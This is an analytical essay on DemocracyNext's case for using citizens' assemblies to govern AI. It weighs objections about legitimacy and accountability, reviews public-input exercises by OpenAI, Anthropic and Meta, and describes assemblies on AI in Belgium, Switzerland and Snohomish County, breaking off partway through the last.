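# DemocracyNext's case for citizens' assemblies in governing artificial intelligence

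## What DemocracyNext proposes and why

DemocracyNext is an international non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lottery study a public question together and recommend what to do about it. Claudia Chwalisz founded it in 2022, after four years at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and advises on public policy. There she compiled a record of some 600 assemblies and led work on standards for running them. She also helped to design the permanent assembly in Paris and the citizens' council in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, which in 2019 became the first permanent body of this kind in the modern world. Her interest grew out of research on populism that she began around 2012. She told Jenny Stefanotti, host of the Denizen podcast, in October 2024 that she had come to believe people turn to populist parties partly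 because they have no real say in decisions that affect them.

DemocracyNext also wants citizens' assemblies to have a part in decisions about artificial intelligence. On its AI governance page, it argues that these decisions are political and social as well as technical, and that technology companies, experts and politicians should not make them alone. So far this is only a proposal. In the version of the page archived in May 2026, the organisation wrote that it had no active project on these questions and invited possible partners to get in touch. In October 2026, its homepage had no heading for AI governance. It listed practical work under cities and regions, culture, the economy and the "more-than-human" world, and put technology and AI under research.

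Most of that research is about a different subject, the use of AI tools inside assemblies. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) describe seven capacities that people exercise when they deliberate, including reasoning, dialogue and collaboration, and ask which tools strengthen them and which replace them. Live translation, for example, lets members respond to one another directly, while a language model that summarises the transcripts for the group does some of the members' work for them. These questions apply to assemblies on any topic, including housing. An assembly is an exercise in governing AI only if it deliberates about AI, such as whether the police may use facial recognition, regardless of the tools it uses.

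### How an assembly works

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines a citizens' assembly as a group that is broadly representative of a community, spends significant time learning and deliberating with the help of facilitators, and forms collective recommendations. The OECD had counted 733 such processes by October 2023, and Chwalisz and colleagues put the worldwide figure above 1,000 in July 2026. Climate, urban planning and infrastructure are common topics.

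An assembly begins when a mayor, minister or president writes to a large random sample of residents, often about 30,000, setting out the question, the meeting dates, the pay and what will happen to the recommendations. Because some groups answer such letters more readily than others, the volunteers do not mirror the population. The organisers therefore hold a second lottery among them, with quotas for characteristics such as gender, age, place and social background.

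An invented example shows what the second draw does. In a town where 60 per cent of adults have no university degree, the organisers post 1,000 letters to recruit an assembly of 20. Of the people who receive a letter, 3 per cent of those without a degree accept, compared with 8 per cent of graduates.

| Illustration only | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 600 | 400 |
| Volunteers | 18 | 32 |
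| Seats | 12 | 8 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 2 in 3 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance that a letter leads to a seat | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

If a single unweighted draw from the 50 volunteers filled the 20 seats, graduates would take about 13 on average. The quotas reduce that to 8, which matches their share of the town, and make a letter equally likely to lead to a seat whichever group receives it. But the quotas cannot correct for any difference between the 18 volunteers without a degree and the 582 other people without one who ignored the letter. If the volunteers trust the authorities more, or care more about the topic, so will the assembly. Kalypso Nicolaidis, a political scientist who has written with Chwalisz, concedes in *Representing European citizens* that people who accept invitations to assemblies on Europe are likely to be keener on Europe than those who do not, and reports that some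 scholars want quotas for attitudes as well. An assembly on AI might attract people who already follow the subject. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, give four reasons to doubt that assemblies represent the public: low acceptance rates, small size, flaws in the population lists and the effects that group members have on each other.

A local assembly usually has around 50 members and meets for five to ten days, while a national one has 100 to 150 and needs longer. Members first get to know one another and discuss the values they share on the issue. The next phase, learning, is the longest. A committee of about ten people with differing perspectives usually chooses the speakers and reading material, and members can ask for more if they think something is missing. Members move between small tables and the full group, weigh what they have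 heard and draft recommendations. The French convention on end-of-life law, which Chwalisz cites as a good example, met for 27 days over four months, heard more than 60 experts and produced 67 recommendations in a 176-page report.

At the end the members vote. A recommendation usually needs the support of at least 75 per cent, often on a scale from one to five where three means roughly "I can live with it". This high threshold also makes it unlikely that a proposal passes because of who happened to be selected. If the public were evenly split, a random group of 50 would contain 38 or more supporters less than once in a thousand draws. But that calculation assumes that members decide independently, and in an assembly they are meant to deliberate together. One persuasive speaker or badly chosen witness could change many votes at once.

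Finally, Chwalisz expects the convener, the body that commissioned the assembly, to answer every recommendation, with a timetable if it agrees and reasons if it does not. In most cases the recommendations remain advisory, but members of Paris's permanent assembly spend nine months drafting a citizens' bill, which the city council must debate and vote on. The convener of a one-off assembly almost always sets the question, whereas in Ostbelgien's permanent system a standing council of 24 citizens decides what each new assembly will discuss. Chwalisz wants more places to move in this direction. Youngs (2026) seems to agree, judging in *Europe’s Tide of Citizen Assemblies* that participation has firmly arrived in Europe but needs a "radically new phase" to have more far-reaching impact.

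### The argument from legitimacy

DemocracyNext does not set out its case for assemblies on AI as a formal argument, so what follows is a rough reconstruction from its AI governance page and a talk Chwalisz gave in Brussels in 2025.

Premise 1: AI affects everyone, through work, education, health care, policing, the media and international security.

DemocracyNext's second premise is that people increasingly agree that AI will have large effects, but disagree about what the harms and benefits will be, who will experience them and which matter most.

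Premise 3: Choices about AI are therefore political. Expert knowledge can inform them but cannot settle them.

Premise 4: Everyone whom these choices affect should have a say, yet not everyone can take part in every decision.

The fifth premise is that a representative group chosen by lottery, and given time to learn and deliberate, can act on behalf of everyone else, and that rotating its members shares the responsibility among more people.

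Conclusion: Such groups should shape how AI develops and how societies use it.

Much of DemocracyNext's rhetoric relies on the third premise. According to *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemocracyNext's summary of the Brussels talk, Chwalisz opened with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that scientific knowledge comes without instructions for its use. Her examples were facial recognition in schools, predictive policing and automated decisions that shape people's lives. The premise is hard to deny in cases like these. An engineer can estimate how often a camera will misidentify a pupil, but the acceptable rate of error, and whether the camera should be there at all, depend on what people value. Other decisions about AI are much more technical, and the premise supports a smaller role for an assembly in those.

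The main difficulty is the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. People cannot all take part in every decision, but that is also the standard argument for electing a parliament. The first four premises support some form of public control over AI, and a legislature that passes an AI law after open debate would satisfy them. The case for a lottery also needs a reason to think that a lottery adds something elections lack.

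Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues (2023), in *The European Citizens' Assembly*, give four reasons for choosing members by lottery rather than election. Elections tend to select people from the upper and middle classes, while a lottery with quotas produces a cross-section. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of serving. Members have no career or party to protect, which makes them harder to capture. And a diverse group, deliberating under good conditions, brings together knowledge that no narrow elite has. The first reason is the strongest, since anyone can check an assembly's composition against census figures. The second is weaker than it looks, because an equal chance of holding power is not an equal share of it, and in a large country the chance is close to nil. Nicolaidis, in *Rejoinder*, answers critics who call the chance equal but tiny by calling it "tiny but equal", and adds that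 most people have no realistic prospect of winning an election either. That is true, but it leaves out the vote, which every citizen can cast at every election.

Chwalisz also argues from the speed of AI adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and if rules come years after a technology, people's habits will already be fixed. This argument is somewhat at odds with proposing a procedure that takes months. DemocracyNext answers that deliberation might usefully slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. That may be true, but an assembly can delay a decision only if whoever has the power to make it agrees to wait.

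### Who authorised them, and who can remove them?

The best-developed objection concerns what happens when an assembly and the wider public disagree. Two political theorists, Cristina Lafont of Northwestern University and Nadia Urbinati of Columbia, raised it in response to Nicolaidis's proposal for a permanent European Citizens' Assembly. Their central argument doesn't depend on anything specific to Europe, so it would apply just as well to an assembly with power over AI.

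Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, ask which body would prevail in a conflict between an elected parliament and an assembly. If the parliament prevails, the assembly is advisory, whatever its founders call it. If the assembly prevails, a few unelected people overrule the representatives of everyone else. Politicians who ignore voters risk losing the next election, but assembly members face no such risk and take no instructions from the public. They are supposed to use their own judgment, based on the evidence and discussion. Since the rest of the population has had neither, its views are likely to differ from the assembly's, and it must then "blindly defer" to conclusions it had no part in reaching.

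This objection is awkward for DemocracyNext because it gets stronger as deliberation gets better. An assembly has wasted its time if none of its members change their minds, but if they do, it no longer thinks like the population from which they were drawn by lottery. Chwalisz tells a story about the French end-of-life convention that illustrates the problem, though she uses it for another purpose. One member opposed euthanasia on religious grounds throughout, but voted for the change in the law because the others had listened to her and she had come to understand them. This is legitimacy in its full sense, a reason to accept a decision one disagrees with. But she acquired that reason over 27 days at the convention, and a believer who stayed at home had no such experience.

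Enzo Rossi, an economist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata who writes for Social Europe, makes a related criticism of the same European proposal. In *No Procedure Can Manufacture a European Demos*, Rossi (2026) argues that assemblies have no electoral mandate and that voters cannot revoke their authority, so no refinement of procedure can make up for the missing elections. The lack of a mandate matters less within a country, where an elected parliament can set up an assembly by law, define its task and abolish it. Where no electorate matches the scale of the decision, as in the European case that worries Rossi, there may be nobody with the standing to grant a mandate. As for revocation, rotation does remove members quickly, but it is not a sanction, because good and bad members alike leave on a fixed date.

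The paper that Chwalisz wrote with Berg, Nicolaidis and Yves Sintomer predates both criticisms but addresses the question of power. They write that an assembly should be "more than just advisory", or it will raise false hopes. They propose that it share authority much as the European Union's institutions do, since none of those can bind the others. In their view, whether a few hundred people can represent hundreds of millions depends on radical openness about how organisers select members and how those members debate.

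Two of the co-authors have since replied to Lafont and Urbinati directly. In *Democracy 3.0 in the 21st Century*, Sintomer accuses the critics of comparing real assemblies with idealized elections. He argues that citizens' relation to their rulers is closer to deference than to accountability, and is often one of distrust or anger. Courts, central agencies, international bodies and corporations already make many important decisions, including how to design the algorithms that shape public debate. He sees no reason why an assembly could not hold power alongside a legislature, as a constitutional court does with unelected judges. Nicolaidis argues that an assembly can be collectively accountable for its work even though its individual members answer to no voter. She writes that there is "no easy answer" to why the many should accept the decisions of a randomly chosen few. She accepts that the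 critics made a strong case against giving assemblies decision-making powers, but asks why an assembly should not share in those powers as one of several bodies with a veto. Rossi overstates her concession by treating it as a surrender and saying that she has abandoned decision-making powers.

Sintomer's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that elections deliver full accountability, but it does not show that assemblies deliver any. His comparison with courts helps less than it might, because judges must follow existing law and publish reasons that other judges can overturn. His choice of comparison matters a good deal for AI, because where a company now decides on its own how its model will behave, voters neither authorised the decision nor can reverse it. An assembly would still lack an electoral mandate, but so does the company it would replace as decision-maker. Where an elected legislature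 is already working on an AI law, the objection still applies in full to an assembly with the power to overrule it.

DemocracyNext's guide cites a 2020 Pew survey of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which an average of 77 per cent thought it important that governments create citizens' assemblies. In a 2021 survey by Sciences Po, the Paris university, between 55 and 71 per cent of respondents in four European countries thought governments should have to carry out what assemblies recommend. These results count against the idea that people find lotteries obviously undemocratic. However, the surveys measured support for assemblies in general, and the test of legitimacy is whether people still accept an assembly when they hate what it recommends.

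The two camps are closer on design than their titles suggest. Lafont and Urbinati would keep assemblies but give them a mediating role. They think the public ignores most assemblies because it has nothing to do in them. Under their proposal, civil society groups would collect signatures for an initiative, an assembly would examine and improve it, and the result would go either to a public authority that had to discuss it or to a referendum. Nicolaidis now thinks setting the agenda may well be an assembly's most important function. Both positions fit what happened in Ireland, where assemblies recommended referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion and the whole electorate then decided. According to Chwalisz, around 100,000 people watched the evidence sessions on abortion online, an audience that is hard to imagine for a panel whose report is ignored.

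An assembly on AI could work the same way, with members drafting a rule that an elected body or the voters must consider and answer publicly. This would meet most of Lafont and Urbinati's demands, and the Paris model that Chwalisz favours already comes close to it. It would give assemblies less power than DemocracyNext sometimes suggests, because the elected body or the voters would still make the final decision.

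### Does a lottery favour the long term?

Chwalisz's other main argument is about incentives. In the Denizen interview she said that elected politicians must think about the next election, raise campaign money and deal with the lobbying that comes with it. Assembly members cannot stand for re-election, so they face none of these pressures, and she concluded that their decisions are "much more focused on the public good". Stefanotti extended the argument to policies whose benefits will arrive after politicians have left office. Politicians find these policies hard to adopt, and people without an office to keep should find it easier. If the argument works, it matters for AI, because much of what people fear or hope for from the technology lies beyond the next election.

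The premise about incentives is plausible, because members who serve for a few months have little to gain from pleasing a donor, and lobbyists have little time to cultivate them. Some of the pressure would presumably shift to the choice of witnesses and the wording of the question. This is a serious possibility in AI because an assembly has to learn from experts, and DemocracyNext itself says that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise. Sintomer lists capture by lobbies among the dangers that assemblies will face.

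The inference from this premise is more doubtful, because not having to seek re-election removes one reason to neglect the future without giving assembly members a reason to care about it. They still have rent, jobs and children at school, and someone whose work an AI system threatens this year will understandably care about this year. The people who will live with the results in 2080 are as absent from an assembly as from a parliament. Re-election also gives politicians a small incentive to think ahead that assembly members lack, since politicians who hope to stay in office for a decade have some cause to worry about how their decisions will look in eight years.

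This argument rests on the same fact as the objection about accountability, which is that nobody can vote assembly members out. Chwalisz thinks this frees members to consider the public good, while Lafont and Urbinati object that it leaves them unaccountable to the public. Anyone who defends assemblies for their independence must also accept some of that unaccountability.

Chwalisz's co-authors seem to recognise that better incentives will not be enough, because they add a duty to represent future generations. Berg and colleagues want their proposed assembly to have a special role in doing this, and Sintomer suggests making it an official function of assemblies. How members would carry it out remains open. Nicolaidis has suggested extra seats for the young and appointed guardians to speak for those who cannot be present. Chwalisz has doubts about a related technique, in which members speak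 as a river or a tree. She told Stefanotti that it can shift people's perspective but is not a sufficient basis for sound decisions, and it is not clear why speaking for the unborn should be much easier.

The long-term argument is therefore a hypothesis about behaviour that researchers could test. They could ask people whether to give something up today for a larger benefit in several decades, let some of them deliberate, give others only the reading material, and put the same choices to elected politicians. The assemblies that Chwalisz described at greatest length in the interview dealt with assisted dying, abortion and same-sex marriage. Those are hard moral questions, but none involves giving something up for a benefit that only later generations will enjoy.

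## Public consultations run by AI companies

In her 2025 talk at the FARI conference in Brussels, Chwalisz added an argument about power to the argument from legitimacy. She argued that overseeing the leading AI firms requires expertise that is mostly held by those firms, so governments and the public depend on the companies they are supposed to watch. Meanwhile, in DemocracyNext's summary, "commercial actors write the terms of their own regulation".

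Recent events in the United States support much of this argument. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that gives the leading AI companies federal approval to meet regularly and set safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building and funding a body to coordinate safety tests before release and the reporting of incidents. It is modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, but no government agency supervises it, as one does the brokers' organisation. However, Austin puts more blame on Congress, for failing to legislate, than on any monopoly of knowledge. The president has also threatened to prosecute the companies if they try to slow down, which suggests that they do not simply write their own rules.

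Unequal knowledge is not in itself a reason to hold a lottery either. Fifty residents chosen at random know less about AI than a regulator's staff, and the obvious remedy is to hire more experts who don't work for the industry. An assembly could at most give such experts a public hearing and let people from outside the industry judge which risks are acceptable.

### What the companies tried

In May 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would try out a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), listed DemocracyNext among the projects that had inspired the company. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI suggested questions, such as when an assistant may give medical advice, and teams could add their own. The grants covered only the behaviour of models, and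 OpenAI said in advance that it did not intend the results to be binding.

Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants, and ten won. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the winners found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with little access to digital technology. One team looked for wording that would appeal across party lines. Over 72 per cent of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans supported each of its American guidelines, including one on vaccine information.

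OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models, and in 2025 the team ran its own consultation. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Staff turned some disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. They did not ask whether the final proposals matched what the participants had meant. In January 2026, after a follow-up study with 982 people, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the participants' criteria for a good answer as a dataset (*CoVal*, 2026).

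Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in one respect by training a model on what members of the public had written. It steers Claude partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles used in training to choose between possible answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, to draft an alternative constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

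To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and the cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with would narrowly fail, at 0.72, while one with the support of 99 per cent of one group and half of the other would score only about 0.5. This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes statements that divide them. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives the example of two statements left out of the constitution, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty. Because the method keeps only what people already agree on, it does not settle the disagreements from which DemocracyNext's argument starts.

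Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored about equally on language and mathematics, but the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This is some evidence that public input can improve a model, but Anthropic called the difference "clear but small", and none of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

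The public had much less effect on the models that Anthropic sold. In March 2024, according to *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. About half the concepts in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own, so the company adopted one of perhaps several dozen new ideas. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the much longer constitution of January 2026, credits colleagues, several Claude models and external reviewers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complains that Anthropic left out the tens of millions of people who use the model. She notes that in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week. But those interviews were largely about how people use and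 hope to use AI, and users are not a sample of the public.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, chose the most established method for its Community Forums, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), by the lab's associate director, explains that representative samples receive briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. The organisers record participants' opinions before and after. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. The next forum, in October 2023, was about chatbots and had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. A third, in October 2024, was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, and covered India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.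 Meta's *Community forums* lists 887 participants for that year, while Landemore says there were more than 1,000.

Meta wrote in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the results had helped shape "some of the most foundational choices" in the design of its AI products, a statement too general to check. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8 per cent of American participants thought AI had a positive impact before the 2023 forum, and 54.4 per cent thought so after it. In September 2025 Siu wrote that Stanford would launch a joint forum on agents that autumn with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and several other companies.

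### Chwalisz's three criticisms

Chwalisz welcomed these experiments but complained that the labs set the agenda, the public's input is only advisory, and the process falls short of established democratic standards.

The complaint about the agenda fits Meta best. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, which helped organise Meta's 2023 forum, participants discussed a series of proposals put to them. The complaint also applies to OpenAI, which wrote in its grant announcement that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" but limited the grants to how models behave. The company said it chose behaviour because it could test changes to it, and acknowledged that the public might also decide questions such as how to distribute AI's benefits. Anthropic's participants had more freedom because they wrote most of the statements themselves. But the moderators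 removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, since they wanted principles for the model's conduct, not rules about who may use it.

The second complaint is accurate, since all three companies kept the final decision. It applies equally to most governments that convene assemblies, but a mayor who ignores an assembly must still face the voters, while a company answers only to its customers, investors and regulators.

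The three cases differ so much in process that a single verdict would be misleading. Chwalisz criticises digital-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people who know little about AI, and unclear impact. Her point about exclusion is fair in the case of Anthropic, which invited only people who said they had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of a product is a much weaker requirement than having discussed it with friends or family, and an assembly would have dealt with the confusion by teaching participants.

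Anthropic's participants also did not deliberate in the sense DemocracyNext intends. They cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, 30 of them compulsory for anyone who wanted to add a statement, and never discussed the statements with one another. Meta's forums were more deliberative, with sampling, briefings, experts and live discussion, and Democracy Technologies notes that they follow established models directly. They were still online and short, with only two sessions in 2023. Although Meta's deliberation was the best of the companies', its account of what it changed is the vaguest, whereas Anthropic can identify the exact principle it added.

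### Oversight or legitimacy?

Chwalisz asked her audience the broader question behind these complaints. Can a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern ever be democratic oversight, or is it a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy? She still called the experiments building blocks for something else.

There is nothing wrong with seeking legitimacy, which OpenAI names as a key goal of its 2025 consultation and which governments that convene assemblies also want. It becomes a problem when a company gets credit for consulting the public regardless of what it does with the answers. Oversight requires that someone outside the company can impose consequences for ignoring those answers, and none of the three consultations gave anyone that power. OpenAI came closest in 2025, when it published its participants' answers and explained why it had rejected some proposals, so that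 critics could at least dispute its reasons. Even Siu, whose lab helped run Meta's forums, writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for more.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks the problem goes deeper than who commissions the process. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which draws on a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han, he argues that real democracy is a struggle between organised groups over power and resources. Through OpenAI's grants, the public could consider questions that AI labs regard as a nuisance, such as how a chatbot should describe disputed views, but not the questions on which profits depend, including who decides when to release a model and who gets the money. Farrell does not think this work is only for show, since he has met many people in the field who sincerely believe in it.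 He thinks they are drawn to it because a random sample is a kind of simplified map of the public, and engineers like building such maps. The sample provides information about what people think, but nobody has authorised it to act for them.

Farrell observes that a president can set aside an assembly's inconvenient conclusions as easily as an AI lab can, and that the members have usually dispersed before the public can complain to them. Parties, unions and campaigns stay together and can press their case again the following year. In the United States, for instance, doctors, patients and donor families argued for about a decade over the rules for allocating donated kidneys, and most of them could accept the result.

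DemocracyNext does not appear to have answered Farrell, so I am inferring its reply from its other positions. It could accept most of the criticism but say that he is describing weak assemblies. A permanent body like the one in Ostbelgien does not disperse, and can choose to ask about release dates or profits. DemocracyNext could add that an open struggle favours whoever is already organised and rich, which in AI means the companies, and that a lottery brings in people whom no lobby represents. I find this persuasive as a case for including assemblies in the struggle, but it does not explain how an assembly would gain any power over a company's profits. Somebody would have to win that power first, presumably through the parties and movements Farrell has in mind.

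### Landemore's faster plan

Landemore, who teaches at Yale and Oxford and advised OpenAI on its 2023 grant programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In August 2026 she concluded that AI companies should do far more. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible if there were time, but because AI may change the world within a few years, she proposes starting online, on the companies' own platforms. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Landemore argues that no government or international body has ever been able to hold a two-way exchange with so many people at once.

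Landemore's plan has three tiers. In the first, AI models would interview people around the world about what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. Reporting the results by region would keep disagreements visible. In the second, people would deliberate online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. In the third, citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene this last stage. The result would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for flouting.

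She acknowledges that the first tier has weaknesses. The people who answer might not represent humanity, the models that summarise their answers reflect values that are often more secular or individualist than those of the societies being summarised, and the companies would control those models. In its defence, she points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. But the correction took decades of organised campaigning, which is largely Farrell's point. It also seems optimistic to expect the slower tiers to take over before the first draft becomes fixed, because companies that had already adopted a draft would have little reason to reopen it.

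Chwalisz's three criticisms apply more strongly to Landemore's first tier than to anything the companies did in 2023, because the companies would own the channel, the interviewer and the software that writes the summary. DemocracyNext's best reply, again an inference, would be that the platforms could deliver invitations, much as the post does for a local assembly, while an independent body set the questions, drew the lottery, kept the data and wrote the report. That body would need other ways to reach people who don't use chatbots, and the companies would promise in advance to answer every recommendation by a fixed date. Landemore moved in this direction a month later in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which called for an assembly independent of the labs and of national governments. Such an arrangement would take longer to set up than a questionnaire inside ChatGPT,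 which may be too slow for anyone who shares her estimate of how little time is left.

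## Assemblies on AI held by public bodies and universities

Assemblies held by public bodies are a better test of Chwalisz's proposal than those held by companies, because a government can turn an assembly's conclusions into law. They also raise the question of which decisions about AI lay people should make. According to DemocracyNext's summary of her Brussels talk, Chwalisz argues that experts "can tell us what's possible", but that public deliberation is needed to establish what is desirable.

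### Decisions close to home

The talk's examples are facial recognition in schools and predictive policing. *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) adds the rules for AI in health care and a university's policy on how students and teachers may use generative AI. It also calls for citizens to deliberate on new EU rules, either in a series of national assemblies that answer the same question or in one assembly for the whole Union.

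In most of these cases, an institution such as a school, police force or hospital is still deciding whether to use an AI system on people in its care. If a hospital wants software to read scans without a radiologist, for example, the question for the public is whether patients should be able to insist on a human reader, even one who misses more tumours than the software.

Stefaan Verhulst co-founded The GovLab, a New York research centre on technology and government. He and Chwalisz call the governance of AI by cities, regions and other subnational bodies "AI localism", and claim four benefits for it. Local people know how a system will affect their schools, hospitals and transport, and their values may differ from those of people elsewhere. Proximity builds trust, because residents can see decisions being made and influence them. It also helps an institution obtain a "social licence", the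 informal consent of a community, which compliance with the law does not guarantee. Finally, citizens' assemblies can make local decisions legitimate and well informed through repeated exchanges between residents, experts and officials.

The first benefit is the most distinctive. The second and third overlap a good deal, since both come from people feeling heard, and a national assembly could also offer the fourth. As evidence that localism works, Verhulst and Chwalisz cite 153 examples in a GovLab database. These show that local governments are active, but they include measures such as official assessments of an algorithm's likely effects, so they provide little evidence about assemblies. Localism is also limited because a city can refuse to buy a chatbot but cannot change how the manufacturer trains it. Verhulst and Chwalisz accept that some governance must be global, though they doubt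 that a global assembly would have any authority to carry out its recommendations.

Belgium, French-speaking Switzerland and Snohomish County in Washington State have held assemblies on AI since 2024. DemocracyNext did not convene them, but they are similar enough to the assemblies it recommends that they can be used to test its case.

### The Belgian panel

While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, convened a panel on the direction the EU should take on AI. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that the organisers invited 16,200 people, more than 1,000 volunteered and 60 became members. A third of the members were aged 16 to 24, because the organisers expected AI to affect the young most. The panel met for three weekends between February and April. The members chose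 their own topics, which the AI companies' consultations mostly did not allow.

The members produced nine messages, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The first was that AI should help workers without replacing them. The members also asked for AI to become part of the school curriculum, for humans to stay involved in what AI systems do, and for the EU to take the lead on global agreements. They added that they had done their share and now expected decision makers to do theirs.

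The panel's report came too late to change the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject. Negotiators had already agreed the text, and the European Parliament passed it in March, before the panel's second weekend. When the panel presented its report, the presidency acknowledged in *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* that a gap remained between the Act and citizens' concerns. The organisers had never promised to change the bill. One of them, Maarten Demarsin, told Wetherall-Grujić that it would be an "amazing success" if the findings influenced the EU's later plans for AI, or if another presidency held its own assembly. The best-documented follow-up is the closing event, where members addressed an audience that included a vice-president of the European Commission. Verhulst and Chwalisz mention the panel only in passing, as something that "was attempted in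 Belgium".

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much harsher. They observed this panel and an earlier one on virtual worlds, and call both "citizenwashing", meaning an illusion of public involvement. Their main evidence is that the panels' conclusions largely matched existing EU policy on investing in new technology, which they say big technology companies had shaped by lobbying. They accept that agreement with official policy is not a problem in itself.

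The accusation fits only part of what the Belgian members wrote. They wanted Europe to invest heavily in its own AI, which Brussels already wanted. But they also warned that a few companies, including OpenAI, had gained enough power to endanger democracy, and they suggested a tax on robots to pay for retraining. Lobbyists for those companies are unlikely to have drafted these points. The panel was weakened less by steering than by the fact that nobody needed its recommendations when they arrived.

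### The Swiss assembly

In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly with the University of Geneva. Its 40 members met for four full days to discuss their fears and expectations about AI and turn them into proposals for politicians and society. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on participation. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend all four days.

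| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing end of the political scale (8 to 10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than people who answered the questionnaire but did not volunteer. The weighted draw more than reversed the difference in education and reduced the one in politics. It could not correct for the roughly 90 per cent who never replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about it. The organisers balanced the group by age, sex, education and political position, but not by feelings about AI, although the questionnaire had asked about them.

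The members made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label to certify work made by humans. They also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in person.

The members also proposed lasting funds for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL hosted and helped fund the assembly, and its professor Marcel Salathé introduced the subject on the first day and spoke again on the second. This doesn't prove that anyone steered the members. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire had said beforehand that they trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Even so, a convener that might benefit from the recommendations should ask someone else to give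 the opening lecture.

As a university, EPFL cannot create a federal office, and it promised only to publicise the proposals and explore how they might feed into later debates. Verhulst and Chwalisz suggested that a university ask how its own students and teachers should use AI. That would have avoided this difficulty, because the university can put the answer into effect itself.

### Snohomish County

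The assembly in Snohomish County came closest to AI localism, and it started with local journalism. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, describes how reporters obtained thousands of pages of chat logs from officials in Everett, a city in the county, who had been trying out ChatGPT. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), officials in the region had used it to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy.

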